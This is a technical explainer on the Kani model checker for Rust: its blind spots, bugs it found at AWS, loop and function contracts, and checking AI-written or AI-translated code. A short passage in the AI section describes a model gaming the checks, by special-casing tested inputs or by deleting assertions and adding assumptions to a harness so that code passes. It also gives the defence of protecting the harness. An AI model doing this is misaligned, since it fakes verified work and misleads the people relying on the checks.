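If two threads increment a shared counter using separate atomic loads and stores, both can read 0 and then store 1, which loses an increment. Kani warns about concurrent code but compiles it as sequential code, so it never checks this interleaving. Kani's documentation says not to trust results for code with atomic operations, and lists `await`, the core of Rust's asynchronous code, as unsupported. It suggests using Loom for concurrent code, which tries to run every possible interleaving of the threads, or Shuttle, which picks interleavings at random and can handle larger programs.

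The proofs also don't cover code in other languages. When Rust calls a C library, the C code runs outside the memory that CBMC models, and the user has to supply a stub. Kani checks that the stub has the right types but not that it behaves like the library. If the real function can return an error code that the stub never returns, the proof doesn't cover that error. The AI-audited wrappers with 213 undefined-behaviour bugs make this kind of call. Delmas and colleagues consider aliasing and foreign code the two most significant gaps in practice.

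Kani replaces any inline assembly with a failing check, so a harness that can reach the assembly won't pass.

Whether a passing check shows that the code finishes depends on how Kani handled the loops. If it unwound them and every unwinding assertion passed, each loop ends within the bound. Users can avoid unwinding by giving a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every iteration. The proof then holds for any number of iterations, but a loop that runs forever can also satisfy the invariant. To rule that out, the user has to name a quantity that shrinks on each iteration and never goes below zero. Kani doesn't prove termination for recursive functions that it checks through a specification instead of unwinding.

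A pass also doesn't cover inputs that the harness excludes, such as the triples that the assumption ruled out for `sum3`. Sometimes the exclusion is harmless. The tutorial's harness for `get_wrapped` allows only lists of up to 4,095 zeros, but the index calculation works the same way for longer lists and doesn't depend on the contents.

Undefined behaviour that Kani doesn't detect can also invalidate its proofs. Kani's *Undefined Behaviour* explains that a program with undefined behaviour could do anything, including violating the properties that Kani checked. A proof that a function never panics therefore assumes that the function has no aliasing violation, which Kani can't confirm.

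The tool itself can also be wrong. According to Kani's documentation, CBMC may have bugs, and by default Kani may incorrectly model a program with more than 65,536 memory objects. The documentation also warns that Kani can miss a real failure when using the option that narrows down which function a run-time call can reach, because the analysis behind that option may exclude a valid target.

Miri covers several of the gaps in the undefined-behaviour checks. The Rust project lists data races, uninitialised data and illegal values among the faults Miri detects.

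| Fault | Kani, on all inputs the harness allows | Miri, on the inputs it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access or use of freed memory | Yes | Yes |
| Uninitialised memory | With an option | Yes |
| Illegal value for a type | With an option | Yes |
| Aliasing violation | No | Yes |
| Data race | No | Yes |

Since each tool covers cases that the other misses, Delmas and colleagues recommend using both.

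### Bugs found in production code

The strongest evidence that exhaustive checking finds what other methods miss comes from s2n-quic, Amazon's QUIC implementation. In a 2023 post for Kani, an s2n-quic developer describes using the tool on critical code that processes terabytes of data or more.

The function `try_fit` works out how many bytes of data fit into the space left in a packet. The packet also has to record the data's length, which in QUIC takes one byte for lengths up to 63 and two bytes for a length of 64. Suppose 65 bytes are left for both. Sixty-four bytes of data would need 66 bytes, so the answer is 63, with one byte left over. Code that always sets aside the same number of bytes for the length will give the wrong answer around this point.

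The developers wrote a harness that compared `try_fit` with a simpler reference model. They used Bolero, a testing framework that can run the same harness as a fuzz test or a Kani proof. Delmas and colleagues report that the fuzzer ran it 16,777,216 times, over more than ten minutes, and found nothing. Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds, near the boundary between one-byte and two-byte lengths. Fuzzers of this type prioritise inputs that reach new parts of the code, which did not steer this one towards the boundary. Ten minutes is a short run, though (Bun's fuzzers have had about 6,000 times as many executions), and a longer one might have found this bug too.

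In Firecracker, Kani checked the rate limiter, which is supposed to stop a virtual machine from exceeding its input and output allowance in any one-second interval. The limiter hands out tokens as time passes, and each operation uses some up. Whether the limit holds depends on exactly when the code reads the clock, which an ordinary test can't control. The harness replaces the clock with a stub, roughly like this:

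```rust
static mut LAST: u64 = 0;

fn any_later_time() -> u64 {
    let now: u64 = kani::any();
    unsafe {
        kani::assume(now >= LAST);    // time never runs backwards
        LAST = now;
    }
    now
}
```

Each reading of the artificial clock can be any time that isn't earlier than the previous one, so the check covers every possible timing. It found several bugs, the most significant being a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its allowance by up to 0.01% if its operations came at the worst moments. This excess would hardly matter to most users, but it breaks the stated limit. The discovery was partly due to the artificial clock, since a fuzzer using the same clock might also have found the error.

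One Kani harness checks Firecracker's code for VirtIO, a standard way for a virtual machine to communicate with its devices through shared memory. A malicious machine could write anything there, so the harness fills that memory with symbolic values. Kani verified that the code follows one section of the VirtIO standard and found another Firecracker bug. A virtual machine could make Firecracker panic during start-up by placing part of a queue at an address reserved for devices.

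Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may access what. Its developers already used differential testing, which runs the same inputs through the real code and a formal model and compares the answers. Even so, Kani found a panic in a function that checks whether a piece of text occurs at least twice in a string. Rust stores text as bytes, and a character such as é takes two of them. Cutting the string between those two bytes causes a panic:

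```rust
let s = "é";
let rest = &s[1..];      // panics: byte 1 is in the middle of the character
```

The function could make such a cut when the search text was a character of this kind. Delmas and colleagues call this a logic bug, but Kani's default checks are enough to catch it because it ends in a panic. Those checks are also enough to catch the VirtIO bug and an overflow that Kani found in s2n-quic's decoding of packet numbers. Only `try_fit` and the rate limiter needed a specification of the correct behaviour.

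Delmas and colleagues summarise their findings as eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing missed, but their own table supports a narrower claim:

| Bugs | Number | What had missed them |
|---|---|---|
| `try_fit`, rate limiter, VirtIO | 3 | Tests and fuzzing |
| Cedar's text search | 1 | Tests and differential testing |
| s2n-quic's packet numbers | 1 | Tests only |
| Hifitime | 6 | Tests only |

Fuzzing independently found the packet-number bug in under a minute, while Kani took 2.8 seconds. The table has no fuzzing result for Hifitime, so it lists only three of the eleven bugs as missed by both tests and fuzzing. It also undercounts Kani's finds, because it has a single entry for the rate limiter, where the harnesses found several bugs.

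The study comes from Kani's developers, who did the work while at Amazon Web Services, which also develops Firecracker, s2n-quic and Cedar. They acknowledge that most of the projects chose to adopt Kani, which may favour code that suits it. Cedar is a partial exception, because it was a deliberate trial on a project that didn't already use Kani. The study also measures the value of failed checks better than the value of passing ones. The most direct evidence of the value of passing checks would be a count of the bugs later found in code Kani had passed, which the paper doesn't give.

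## Why loops and arithmetic make proofs expensive, and how contracts help

Firecracker's rate limiter depends on a three-statement loop that Kani couldn't check within an hour. The loop belongs to a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. Slightly rewritten, the function is:

```rust
fn gcd(x: u64, y: u64) -> u64 {
    let (mut a, mut b) = (x, y);
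    while b != 0 {
        let rest = a % b;    // remainder of a divided by b
        a = b;
        b = rest;
    }
    a
}
```

Starting from 48 and 18, the pair (a, b) becomes (18, 12), then (12, 6), then (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Firecracker calls `gcd` to simplify the refill rate when it creates a `TokenBucket`, the object that hands out the limiter's tokens. For example, 1,000 tokens every 600 milliseconds becomes 5 tokens every 3 milliseconds.

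### How the formula grows

Delmas and colleagues wrote a harness that lets `x` and `y` be any positive 64-bit numbers and asserts that the result divides both. The loop runs longest on neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, such as 13 and 8, because the remainders then shrink as slowly as possible. For 64-bit numbers it never makes more than 93 passes, so a bound of 94 covers every execution. With that bound, the run timed out after one hour.

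The number of equations in the formula grows in proportion to the bound times the size of the loop body. For `gcd`, that is 94 copies of three assignments, plus the guards and checks. Nesting loops multiplies the number of copies. If an outer and an inner loop make ten passes each, a bound of 11 can produce 121 copies of the inner body, and a third level would make it 1,331. Function calls have a similar effect, because the program Kani checks includes the called function's code at every call. A loop that called `gcd` ten times could add 940 copies of those three assignments.

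The `#[kani::unwind]` attribute sets the same bound for every loop in a harness, so a loop that needs two copies may get 94. CBMC accepts a separate bound for each loop, but Kani's documentation warns that the labels that identify the loops are likely to change between versions.

No bound works for `gcd` over all 64-bit numbers. With a bound of 20, the unwinding assertion fails, which leaves the other checks undecided. With a bound of 94, the solver runs out of time. Larger checks can also run out of memory, and Kani may then crash without printing an error. In all these cases, the user learns nothing about whether the function is correct.

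### Arithmetic, text and heap data

The time a proof takes depends on what the loop body computes as well as on the number of copies. In Kani's tutorial, checking a loop that clears up to 100 elements of a buffer takes about 3.8 seconds, although that loop makes more passes than `gcd` does. According to the same tutorial, some proofs scale poorly even to five passes.

Adding two 64-bit numbers takes 64 steps, one per binary column. Long multiplication produces a row for each of the 64 digits, and adding the rows takes about 64 × 64, or 4,096, steps. A remainder is at least as hard. A common way to encode `r = a % b` is to require that `q * b + r` equals `a` for some whole number `q`, with `r` less than `b`, so each remainder encoded this way contains a multiplication with an unknown factor.

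Multiplication is also hard to reason about backwards, from a result to its inputs. Suppose that `N` is the product of two large primes:

```rust
let p: u64 = kani::any();
let q: u64 = kani::any();
kani::assume(p > 1 && q > 1);
assert!(p as u128 * q as u128 != N);
```

A counterexample would be a pair of factors of `N`, and some widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Kani's documentation gives a similar example, reversing a cryptographic hash, where the harness is easy to write but the check is unlikely ever to finish.

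In `gcd`, each remainder feeds into the next, up to 93 times. The solver could rule out an overflow in `sum3` from the zeros in the upper columns alone, but it has no such shortcut for `gcd`, because the low bits of a remainder depend on all the bits of both inputs. *Function Contracts* (2024), an earlier post by the Kani team, got a similar check to finish by restricting both inputs to at most 255. That leaves 65,025 of about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs.

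Floating-point numbers, which store a value as digits and an exponent, add further cases to check. Each operation has to line up the exponents, round the result and allow for infinity and "not a number". One loop in Hifitime multiplies a number by increasing powers of ten until nothing is left after the decimal point. Delmas and colleagues report that CBMC needed 91.8 seconds to check this loop, although it makes at most 19 passes.

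Text and heap data slow proofs down because their size and layout can vary. A parser often has to read more than 10 or 20 characters before it does anything strange, and each character can lead to a different path through the code. If a list has a symbolic length, a later read could hit any of several memory positions, and the formula has to allow for all of them. Kani's tutorial estimates that a simple check on a product inventory with a symbolic starting size of two takes a couple of minutes.

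### How much a faster checker helps

Part of the cost depends on the tool. Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Case Studies*, compared Kani with their own bounded model checker, SeaBMC, which reads LLVM code. They wrote 83 harnesses for four Rust libraries:

| Library | What it provides | Harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| TinyVec | Lists of limited capacity | 38 |
| SmallVec | Lists that move to the heap when they grow | 29 |
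| SeaVec | A minimal list type | 9 |
| `Result` | The standard type for returning errors | 7 |

A typical harness adds at most four symbolic elements to a list and asserts that the length grows by one each time. Kani and SeaBMC ran the same harnesses, checked for out-of-bounds memory access, and had a 30-minute limit per harness. Kani timed out on five harnesses and SeaBMC on one. SeaBMC was usually about ten times faster.

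One likely reason is that LLVM simplifies the program before SeaBMC checks it. In one example, the final assertion is equivalent to checking that an unsigned number is at least zero, which is always true. LLVM removed this assertion, whereas Kani passed it to the solver.

But the times exclude that preparation. In Tafese and colleagues' other case study, on a compiler named Winch, 14 harnesses took about 90 seconds in total, but SeaBMC itself ran for only 14 seconds. If preparation took a similar share in the comparison with Kani, counting it would make SeaBMC's lead much smaller. Kani's times leave out compilation too, so the study doesn't show which tool is faster from start to finish. The timeouts are probably better evidence for SeaBMC, though there were few of them.

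SeaBMC can also drop any execution that panics instead of reporting it. Across 24 TinyVec harnesses, this made the checks 2.4 times faster on average, and one harness that had hit the 30-minute limit finished in 54 seconds. But the checks then no longer show that the code can't panic.

The Winch study took more human time than computing time. The 14 harnesses cover about 3,300 lines and took three person-months to write, largely because the team had to work out what each part of the compiler required from the others. They also had to replace hash maps, which SeaBMC couldn't handle well, with stubs.

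A faster checker still has to unroll the loop, copying its body once per iteration. Delmas and colleagues note that SeaBMC doesn't support contracts, which Kani uses to avoid this copying.

### Replacing a loop with an invariant

A loop invariant lets Kani check a loop without a bound. Kani's *Loop Contracts* demonstrates this with a countdown, shown here with small changes:

```rust
let mut n: u64 = kani::any();
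kani::assume(n >= 1);

#[kani::loop_invariant(n >= 1)]
while n > 1 {
    n -= 1;
}
assert!(n == 1);
```

Without the invariant, Kani would need about 18 quintillion copies of the loop body. With it, the check takes 0.39 seconds, because Kani treats the loop roughly as if the programmer had written this:

```rust
assert!(n >= 1);             // the invariant holds at the start
n = kani::any();             // jump to an arbitrary pass
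kani::assume(n >= 1);        // where the invariant holds
if n > 1 {
    n -= 1;                  // make one more pass
    assert!(n >= 1);         // the invariant still holds
    kani::assume(false);     // stop following this path
}
assert!(n == 1);             // the loop has ended
```

This is a proof by induction. The base case is that the invariant holds before the loop starts. The inductive step is that if the invariant holds before a pass, it holds afterward. It therefore holds after any number of passes. When the loop ends, `n > 1` is false and `n >= 1` is true, so `n` must be 1.

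The listing omits that Kani's actual translation, as Delmas and colleagues describe it, runs the loop body exactly twice, first from the loop's real starting values and then from the arbitrary state. Kani introduces the arbitrary values only after the first run, so the variables keep their real values if the loop condition is false from the start. Two runs are enough however many times the real loop iterates.

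Kani gives arbitrary values only to the variables that the loop can change. It infers which variables these are, but if it misses one, the proof fails and the user has to name that variable in a `loop_modifies` clause.

Finding the right invariant is the hard part. According to the Kani project, the most common mistake is to choose one that is too weak. If the invariant in the countdown were `n >= 0`, the final assertion would fail. The real loop never reaches 0, but the invariant allows that value, which also ends the loop.

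An invariant can also pass but prove less than a reader might expect. Kani's documentation gives a binary search example whose invariant is that the two ends of the search range stay in order and within the array. Together with a termination check, this shows that the search never reads outside the array and always finishes. It doesn't show that the search finds the target, because the invariant doesn't involve the target, so code with the comparison reversed would also pass.

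### Checking `gcd` without a bound

For `gcd`, the useful invariant is that the common divisors of `a` and `b` stay the same as `a` and `b` change. For example, the pairs (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0) all have the common divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6. When `b` reaches 0, the common divisors are the divisors of `a`, and the largest of those is `a` itself.

Delmas and colleagues wrote this as an invariant. In the version below, `common(d, p, q)` is short for `p % d == 0 && q % d == 0`:

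```rust
#[kani::requires(x > 0 && y > 0)]
#[kani::ensures(|&r| r > 0)]             // r is the result
fn gcd(x: u64, y: u64) -> u64 {
    let (mut a, mut b) = (x, y);
    #[kani::loop_invariant(
        // each d divides x and y exactly when it divides a and b
        kani::forall!(|d: u64 in (1, a.saturating_add(1))|
            common(d, x, y) == common(d, a, b))
        && a > 0)]
    #[kani::loop_decreases(b)]
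    while b != 0 { /* as before */ }
    a
}
```

`forall!` is a quantifier, a statement about every value in a range, here every `d` from 1 to `a`. The `loop_decreases` line gives the shrinking quantity that proves the loop ends. That quantity is `b`, since the remainder of a division by `b` is always smaller than `b`.

The check needs an SMT solver, in this case Z3. With a SAT solver, CBMC writes out a quantified statement once for each value in the range, so the range has to be fixed in advance. Kani warns the user if the range exceeds 1,000 values. With Z3, all 202 checks passed in 0.54 seconds.

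That is much better than an hour without an answer, but the two runs tried to prove different things. The bounded harness asserted that the result divides both inputs, while the `ensures` line requires only that the result is above zero. Delmas and colleagues wanted to prove the stronger statement, which should follow from the invariant by setting `d` equal to the result. But Z3 has to find that value of `d` itself and couldn't for 64-bit remainders, so they weakened the statement. The weaker one is much easier to prove because the new `a` is always the old `b`, which the loop condition guarantees isn't zero.

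The invariant printed in the paper also has a flaw. It compares common divisors only up to `a`, and a pass of the loop can break it. When `x` = 10, `y` = 10, `a` = 1 and `b` = 10, the only `d` to consider is 1, which divides everything, so the invariant holds. One more pass gives `a` = 10 and `b` = 1. Now `d` can be 10, which divides `x` and `y` but not `b`, so the invariant fails.

The real loop never reaches that state, but the inductive step has to cover it, so Kani should have reported a failure. The code that Delmas and colleagues ran may differ from the printed version, or the quantifier may not have reached the solver as they intended. It is easy to confirm by hand that the result is positive and the loop ends, but the 0.54-second run is weak evidence that Kani can prove anything about the common divisors.

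Simpler invariants can also save a lot of time. For the Hifitime loop that took 91.8 seconds, the invariant requires only that the power of ten stay between 0 and 19. With this invariant and a termination measure, the check took 0.2 seconds.

### Function contracts

The `requires` and `ensures` lines form a function contract. `requires` gives the precondition, which must hold before the call, and `ensures` gives the postcondition, which will hold after it. A contract also has a write set, the memory that the function may change. The usual notation is a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

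```
{ P }  C  { Q }
```

This means that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For a function `f` with input x and result r, Delmas and colleagues write the contract as

```
{ Pre(x) }   r ← f(x)   { Post(x, r)  ∧  frame }
```

where "frame" says that nothing outside the write set has changed. For `gcd`, Pre is "x and y are above zero", Post is "r is above zero", and the write set is empty because `gcd` changes none of its caller's memory. If a function does change its argument, the postcondition can refer to the earlier value. For example, `*v == old(*v) + 1` says that the function adds one to whatever `v` points to.

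The harness that checks a contract only has to supply the inputs:

```rust
#[kani::proof_for_contract(gcd)]
#[kani::solver(z3)]
fn check_gcd() {
    gcd(kani::any(), kani::any());
}
```

Kani assumes the precondition, runs the function symbolically, asserts the postcondition, and checks that the function writes only to memory in its write set. This produces an ordinary formula, as any other harness does.

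### Using the contract in place of the function

Once a contract has passed, Kani can use it instead of the function when it checks the function's callers. A harness for `TokenBucket::new` asks for this with the attribute `#[kani::stub_verified(gcd)]`. The call to `gcd` then becomes, in effect:

```rust
assert!(size > 0 && refill_time > 0);    // the precondition
let factor: u64 = kani::any();           // any result
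kani::assume(factor > 0);                // that the contract allows
```

Delmas and colleagues report that replacing the loop and its remainder operations with a contract cut the check of `TokenBucket::new` from hours to seconds, for all 64-bit inputs. In Hifitime, the same technique resolved many timeouts caused by rechecking one shared loop in every caller.

The weak postcondition allows `gcd` to return 7 for 1,000 and 600, or even 5,000. `TokenBucket::new` divides both numbers by the result, so a result above zero is enough to rule out a division by zero at that point. But integer division by 5,000 turns both numbers into 0, so a harness asserting that the simplified rate equals the original one would fail, even though the real `gcd` gives the right answer. A stronger postcondition would fix this, if the solver could prove it. Preconditions have the opposite trade-off, because a stronger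 one makes the function easier to verify but rules out callers that can't guarantee it.

That failure would be a false alarm. A verified contract can cause these but can't hide a real failure, because Kani considers every result that meets the postcondition, which includes every result the function can produce.

An ordinary stub has no such guarantee. In Kani's example, a program picks a random number and uses it as an index into a five-element list. If the stub for the random number generator always returns 4, the check passes, but the real program panics on any number above 4. A proof that uses a stub therefore depends on the stub allowing everything the real function can do. The harness for `TokenBucket::new` uses a verified contract for `gcd` but still needs an ordinary stub for the system clock, which Kani can't model.

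A verified contract can also be wrong for inputs that its harness leaves out. Kani's design document, *Function Contracts*, says that Kani won't use a contract in place of a function unless at least one harness checks the contract, and that by default all such harnesses must pass first. But users are responsible for making those harnesses cover every input. The 2024 post limited the inputs of `gcd` to 255 inside the harness and then used the contract for much larger numbers, which the Kani team acknowledged was unsound. They recommended putting such a limit in the precondition, where Kani checks it at every call. Kani's *Contracts* avoids the problem with an 8-bit version of the function, for which 255 is the largest possible input.

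The checks of `gcd` therefore differ in what they cover:

| Check | Inputs | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop copied out 94 times | All positive 64-bit numbers | Result divides both inputs | No answer in an hour |
| Loop invariant with Z3 | All positive 64-bit numbers | Result is above zero and the loop ends | Passed in 0.54 seconds |
| Recursive version with a contract | 1 to 255 | Result divides both inputs | Passed |

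None of the three specifications requires the result to be the greatest common divisor, so a function that always returned 1 would meet them all. The 2024 post proposes a separate harness to check that property. The harness has to run the real `gcd` instead of relying on its contract, because the contract would also allow smaller divisors.

### Recursion, generic functions and other limits

The 2024 post uses a version of `gcd` that calls itself instead of looping:

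```rust
let rest = max % min;
if rest == 0 { min } else { gcd(min, rest) }
```

Without a contract, Kani would have to unroll the recursion to at least 68 levels to cover the inputs that `TokenBucket::new` allows. With a contract, it needs only one level, because it can use induction over the recursive calls, just as it does over the passes of a loop. While checking the function, Kani replaces the recursive call with the contract, so it asserts that `min` and `rest` meet the precondition and assumes that the result meets the postcondition.

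The argument works only if the calls eventually stop, which Kani doesn't check for recursive functions. Consider this version:

```rust
#[kani::requires(x != 0 && y != 0)]
#[kani::ensures(|r| *r != 0 && x % *r == 0 && y % *r == 0)]
fn gcd(x: u64, y: u64) -> u64 {
    gcd(x, y)
}
```

If the inner call returns a common divisor, so does the outer one, and the function meets its contract. But when run, it never returns, because it calls itself until the program runs out of stack space. Delmas and colleagues explain that if two functions with contracts call each other, Kani stops with an error when it compiles them.

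Kani checks a contract on a generic function separately for each type, so a proof for lists of bytes doesn't apply to lists of strings. Contracts also don't cover calls whose target the program chooses at run time.

Loop contracts have smaller gaps, some of which are known bugs. According to Kani's documentation, they don't work on `while let` loops, and the quantity in `loop_decreases` has to be a single integer expression. If that expression is a field of a larger object, the termination check always fails, even when the field does decrease. Kani also doesn't check whether a loop contract changes the program's variables, and one that does could make a false proof pass.

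## Checking code that an AI has written

A failed check gives a programmer the line at fault and often an input that triggers the failure. An AI model can use the same information. In a generate, check and repair loop, the model writes a function, Kani or another checker runs on it, and a script sends any failure back to the model, which writes a new version:

```
code = model(task)
repeat up to N times:
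    result = checker(code, harness)
    if result is success: stop and keep the code
    code = model(task, code, result)
give up
```

How much each round helps depends on the message that goes back:

| Result | What the message contains | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | The line, and often a suggested correction | Correct the types or the ownership |
| Failed safety check | The operation and line, such as "attempt to add with overflow" | Rewrite that operation |
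| Failed assertion with a counterexample | An input that gives a wrong result | Work through the input and correct the logic |
| Failed unwinding assertion | Only that a loop may run past the bound | Raise the bound or write a loop invariant |
| Timeout | Nothing about whether the code is right | Simplify the code or the harness and hope |

An AI model can pass a fixed set of tests by special-casing the inputs it has seen, for instance with `if x == 1023 { return 0; }`. This doesn't work against a bounded model checker, because the next run covers every input again and the solver will return a different counterexample if one exists.

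### An early experiment with ChatGPT

Soon after ChatGPT became popular, the Kani team tried the loop by hand on functions of at most ten lines. They asked for a Rust function that computes the integer average of two integers, and ChatGPT wrote:

```rust
fn integer_average(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 {
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

The team's harness called the function with two symbolic values. In 0.7 seconds, Kani reported that `a + b` can overflow, since an `i32` can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. The team told ChatGPT about the overflow, and it wrote a version that detects it, prints a warning and returns the largest `i32`.

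That version passed because it never overflows or panics. But it returns 2,147,483,647 as the average of 2,147,483,647 and 1, when the right answer is 1,073,741,824. It returns the same number when both inputs are −2,000,000,000.

The team saw that the function was incomplete and asked for a fix that "does not throw any error". The third version was:

```rust
num1 / 2 + num2 / 2 + (num1 % 2 + num2 % 2) / 2
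```

Kani passed this too, and the team accepted it. It is still slightly wrong. Rust's integer division rounds towards zero, so the formula gives 0 as the average of 0 and 1, but 1 as the average of −1 and 2, although both averages are 0.5. The harness couldn't catch this because it had no assertion about the result. One more line would have been enough:

```rust
assert!(result as i64 == (a as i64 + b as i64) / 2);
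```

The team's other example did have a specification, a simple loop they wrote to find the lowest zero bit of a 32-bit number. They asked ChatGPT for a faster version and had Kani check that the two agree on every input. ChatGPT's first version failed, and Kani gave 2,147,483,647 as a counterexample. In their next message to ChatGPT, the team mistyped this number as 2,147,483,674, where the two functions do agree.

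ChatGPT's second version no longer overflowed, but it returned 0 for every input except the largest, which is wrong for all smaller odd numbers. Kani produced another counterexample, the team copied it correctly, and the third version passed in 5.3 seconds. This result is much stronger than the one for the average because it proves that the fast function matches the slow one on all 4.3 billion inputs.

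### How the loop fails

ChatGPT's second version of the average function removed the reported overflow but introduced another fault. The checker would have rejected this repair only if it had been given a specification of what the result should be.

A model that can edit the harness has an easier way to pass. It can delete the failing assertion, or add an assumption:

```rust
kani::assume(0 <= a && a < 1000 && 0 <= b && b < 1000);
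```

With this line, ChatGPT's original `(a + b) / 2` passes, but the check covers one million of about 18 quintillion possible input pairs. The simplest defence is to keep the harness and the specification in files the model can't change, though that works only if someone has written a good specification.

Timeouts are harder to deal with because they don't show whether the code is wrong or merely hard to check. The model may rewrite a correct function several times. After a timeout, a loop can either accept code without a proof or reject code that may be correct.

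### Code that comes without a specification

An AI-written codebase may have hundreds of functions and no stated property for any of them. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a tool that has AI agents propose the properties and then checks them with CBMC for C or Kani for Rust.

They found that AI-written systems code often relies on its callers for safety. This function, written here as an illustration, has the weakness they describe:

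```rust
pub fn read_u16(data: &[u8], at: usize) -> u16 {
    u16::from_le_bytes([data[at], data[at + 1]])
}
```

`read_u16` panics if `at` is too close to the end of `data`. The program works if every existing caller checks the length first, but the function is public, and a new caller might not check.

An agent reads the function, the code that calls it and a summary of the codebase to find the intended property. It then proposes a precondition and a postcondition, working down from the top-level functions so that each contract reflects what callers need and doesn't just restate what the code does. It has to write them in a small language that a parser can translate by fixed rules into `kani::assume` and `kani::assert`. It can also state what a correct function would compute, for example that decoding an encoded value returns the original. Another agent decides which optional arithmetic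 checks make sense for each function.

BMC-Agent then checks each function separately. It replaces any functions it calls with stubs based on their contracts, so the size of each formula depends on one function rather than the whole program. The default bound is 4, and each check has a time limit of 120 seconds. If Kani reports that the bound is too low, BMC-Agent tries 16. If Kani times out, BMC-Agent shortens the lists in the harness from four elements to two, then one. A clean result can therefore mean only that, for lists of one element, the function meets an AI's guess at its contract.

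Guessed contracts also produce many false alarms, so each counterexample has to pass several filters. BMC-Agent checks whether real callers could supply the inputs, repeats the proof attempt with the real functions in place of the stubs, and, for C, compiles a small program that runs the function on the counterexample. Finally, it uses fixed rules and an AI reviewer to judge whether the situation could arise in practice. If it couldn't, an agent proposes a change, such as a stricter precondition that every known caller meets. An automatic guard rejects changes that might hide real bugs, and the check runs again.

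Sun and colleagues report 62 confirmed bugs:

| Code | Language | Size | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C compiler written by Claude | Rust | About 50,000 lines | 25 |
| VibeOS, a hobby operating system written largely with AI | C | About 15,000 lines | 34 |
| Five established libraries, including OpenSSL and jq | C | Selected functions | 2 |
| A Realtek network driver | C | Four source files | 1 |

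In the Rust compiler, 24 of the 25 bugs were panics, mostly in public helper functions like `read_u16`. Existing callers generally avoid the bad inputs, so users wouldn't see these crashes today, but a future caller could trigger them. The remaining bug was in `align_up`, which should round a number up to a multiple of another. On overflow it returned a number that wasn't a multiple without panicking, so only a postcondition about the result caught the bug.

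In the C results, the filters had to remove many false alarms. On VibeOS's 675 functions, BMC-Agent had 145 counterexamples left after merging duplicates. The reviewer judged 34 realistic, 85 unrealistic and 26 uncertain, so about three-quarters did not count as bugs. In one file of libxml2, a heavily tested XML parsing library, all 127 raw counterexamples were false alarms.

Some of the 34 are also debatable. Sixteen are in stb_truetype, an older, human-written font library that VibeOS bundles, so they are weak evidence about AI-written code. Another is that `net_get_mac` crashes if its caller passes a null pointer, but nothing in VibeOS calls the function, and many C programmers would consider a null pointer the caller's mistake. This problem can't arise in safe Rust, where references are never null.

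The filters can also accept a bad counterexample for a real bug. To work out how much memory to allocate, VibeOS's `calloc` multiplies the number of elements by the size of each without checking for overflow, a bug that someone had already reported independently. But the first counterexample that BMC-Agent confirmed has 2^63 elements of size 0, so the product is 0 and doesn't overflow. With the overflow check switched on, CBMC found one that does overflow, with 2^63 elements of size 2.

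The number of bugs BMC-Agent misses is unknown. The primary failure mode, according to Sun and colleagues, is that an agent infers a contract that is too weak and the check passes with no sign of a problem. They also acknowledge that the tool will miss bugs that appear only after more than four passes of a loop.

### The old program as a specification

Checking an AI's translation of a program into Rust avoids much of this guesswork, because the old program already defines the right output for each input. In equivalence checking, a harness runs both versions on the same symbolic values and asserts that the results are equal, as the Kani team did with the two bit-finding functions. With a bounded model checker, this covers all executions up to the bound.

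Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, built such a loop around Kani. Since Kani can't read C, C++ or Go, their tool first needs the old program in Rust. It compiles the program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and another tool, rWasm, converts this into Rust by fixed rules. The result reads like assembly language and is more than ten times as long as the AI's version, but it only has to serve as a reference:

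```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn same_result() {
    let x: i32 = kani::any();
    assert!(ai_version(x) == reference(x));
}
```

VERT compares the two versions in three stages, each limited to 120 seconds. It runs random tests, then Kani with unwinding assertions off, and finally Kani with them on. Yang and colleagues call the second stage bounded verification and the third full verification. Bounded verification can miss differences in later passes of a loop.

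They tried VERT mostly on short solutions to programming-contest problems. With Anthropic's Claude-2, and up to 20 attempts per program, the numbers of Rust translations that passed were:

| Original language | Programs | Compiled | Random tests | Bounded verification | Full verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 569 | 539 | 295 | 233 | 19 |
| C | 520 | 339 | 209 | 193 | 15 |
| Go | 341 | 317 | 195 | 159 | 9 |

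Only 43 of the 585 translations that passed bounded verification also passed full verification. Loops were the main obstacle. Among the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% loop explicitly over an input. When the input is a list, even VERT's full verification tries only lists up to the length in a sample call.

The study also measured how much the counterexamples helped. Within 20 attempts, 29 of the C translations passed bounded verification when VERT left the counterexamples out of its retry prompts, and 193 passed when it included them. The number that passed random tests rose only from 195 to 209. The most likely explanation is that Kani's counterexamples exposed faults at unusual inputs, which random tests seldom hit.

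Programs with many pointers were harder. Yang and colleagues took 14 C programs of 7 to 158 lines from real projects, including a compression library and a URL parser. Seven translations passed random tests. Two of those, from originals of 13 and 17 lines, also passed bounded verification, but Kani timed out on the other five. The team then verified three of those five by hand with Verus, which uses loop invariants instead of unwinding loops. One 15-line function needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

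### Newer translations and false alarms

Newer models translate small programs far more reliably than Claude-2. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol translate 519 C programs from VERT's collection. The programs average 13.3 lines, and the longest has 154. Kim and colleagues then checked the Rust translations with VERT and with their own tool, R2C2, in which AI agents write proofs that need no bound.

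VERT, with each loop unwound up to 14 times, validated 158 translations, reported a counterexample for 132 and gave no result for 229. R2C2 proved 486 correct, including 120 of the 132 for which VERT had a counterexample. None of those 120 counterexamples was genuine:

| Cause of the false alarm | Translations |
|---|---|
| VERT supplied invalid inputs, such as an array with an unrelated length | 65 |
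| VERT demanded equal results where the C program has undefined behaviour | 32 |
| VERT's preparation changed the program, for example by shortening its floating-point numbers | 23 |

C allows any outcome after undefined behaviour, so a Rust version that panics there is a valid translation. R2C2 therefore proves refinement instead of equality, which means that the Rust program can only do things the C program could also do.

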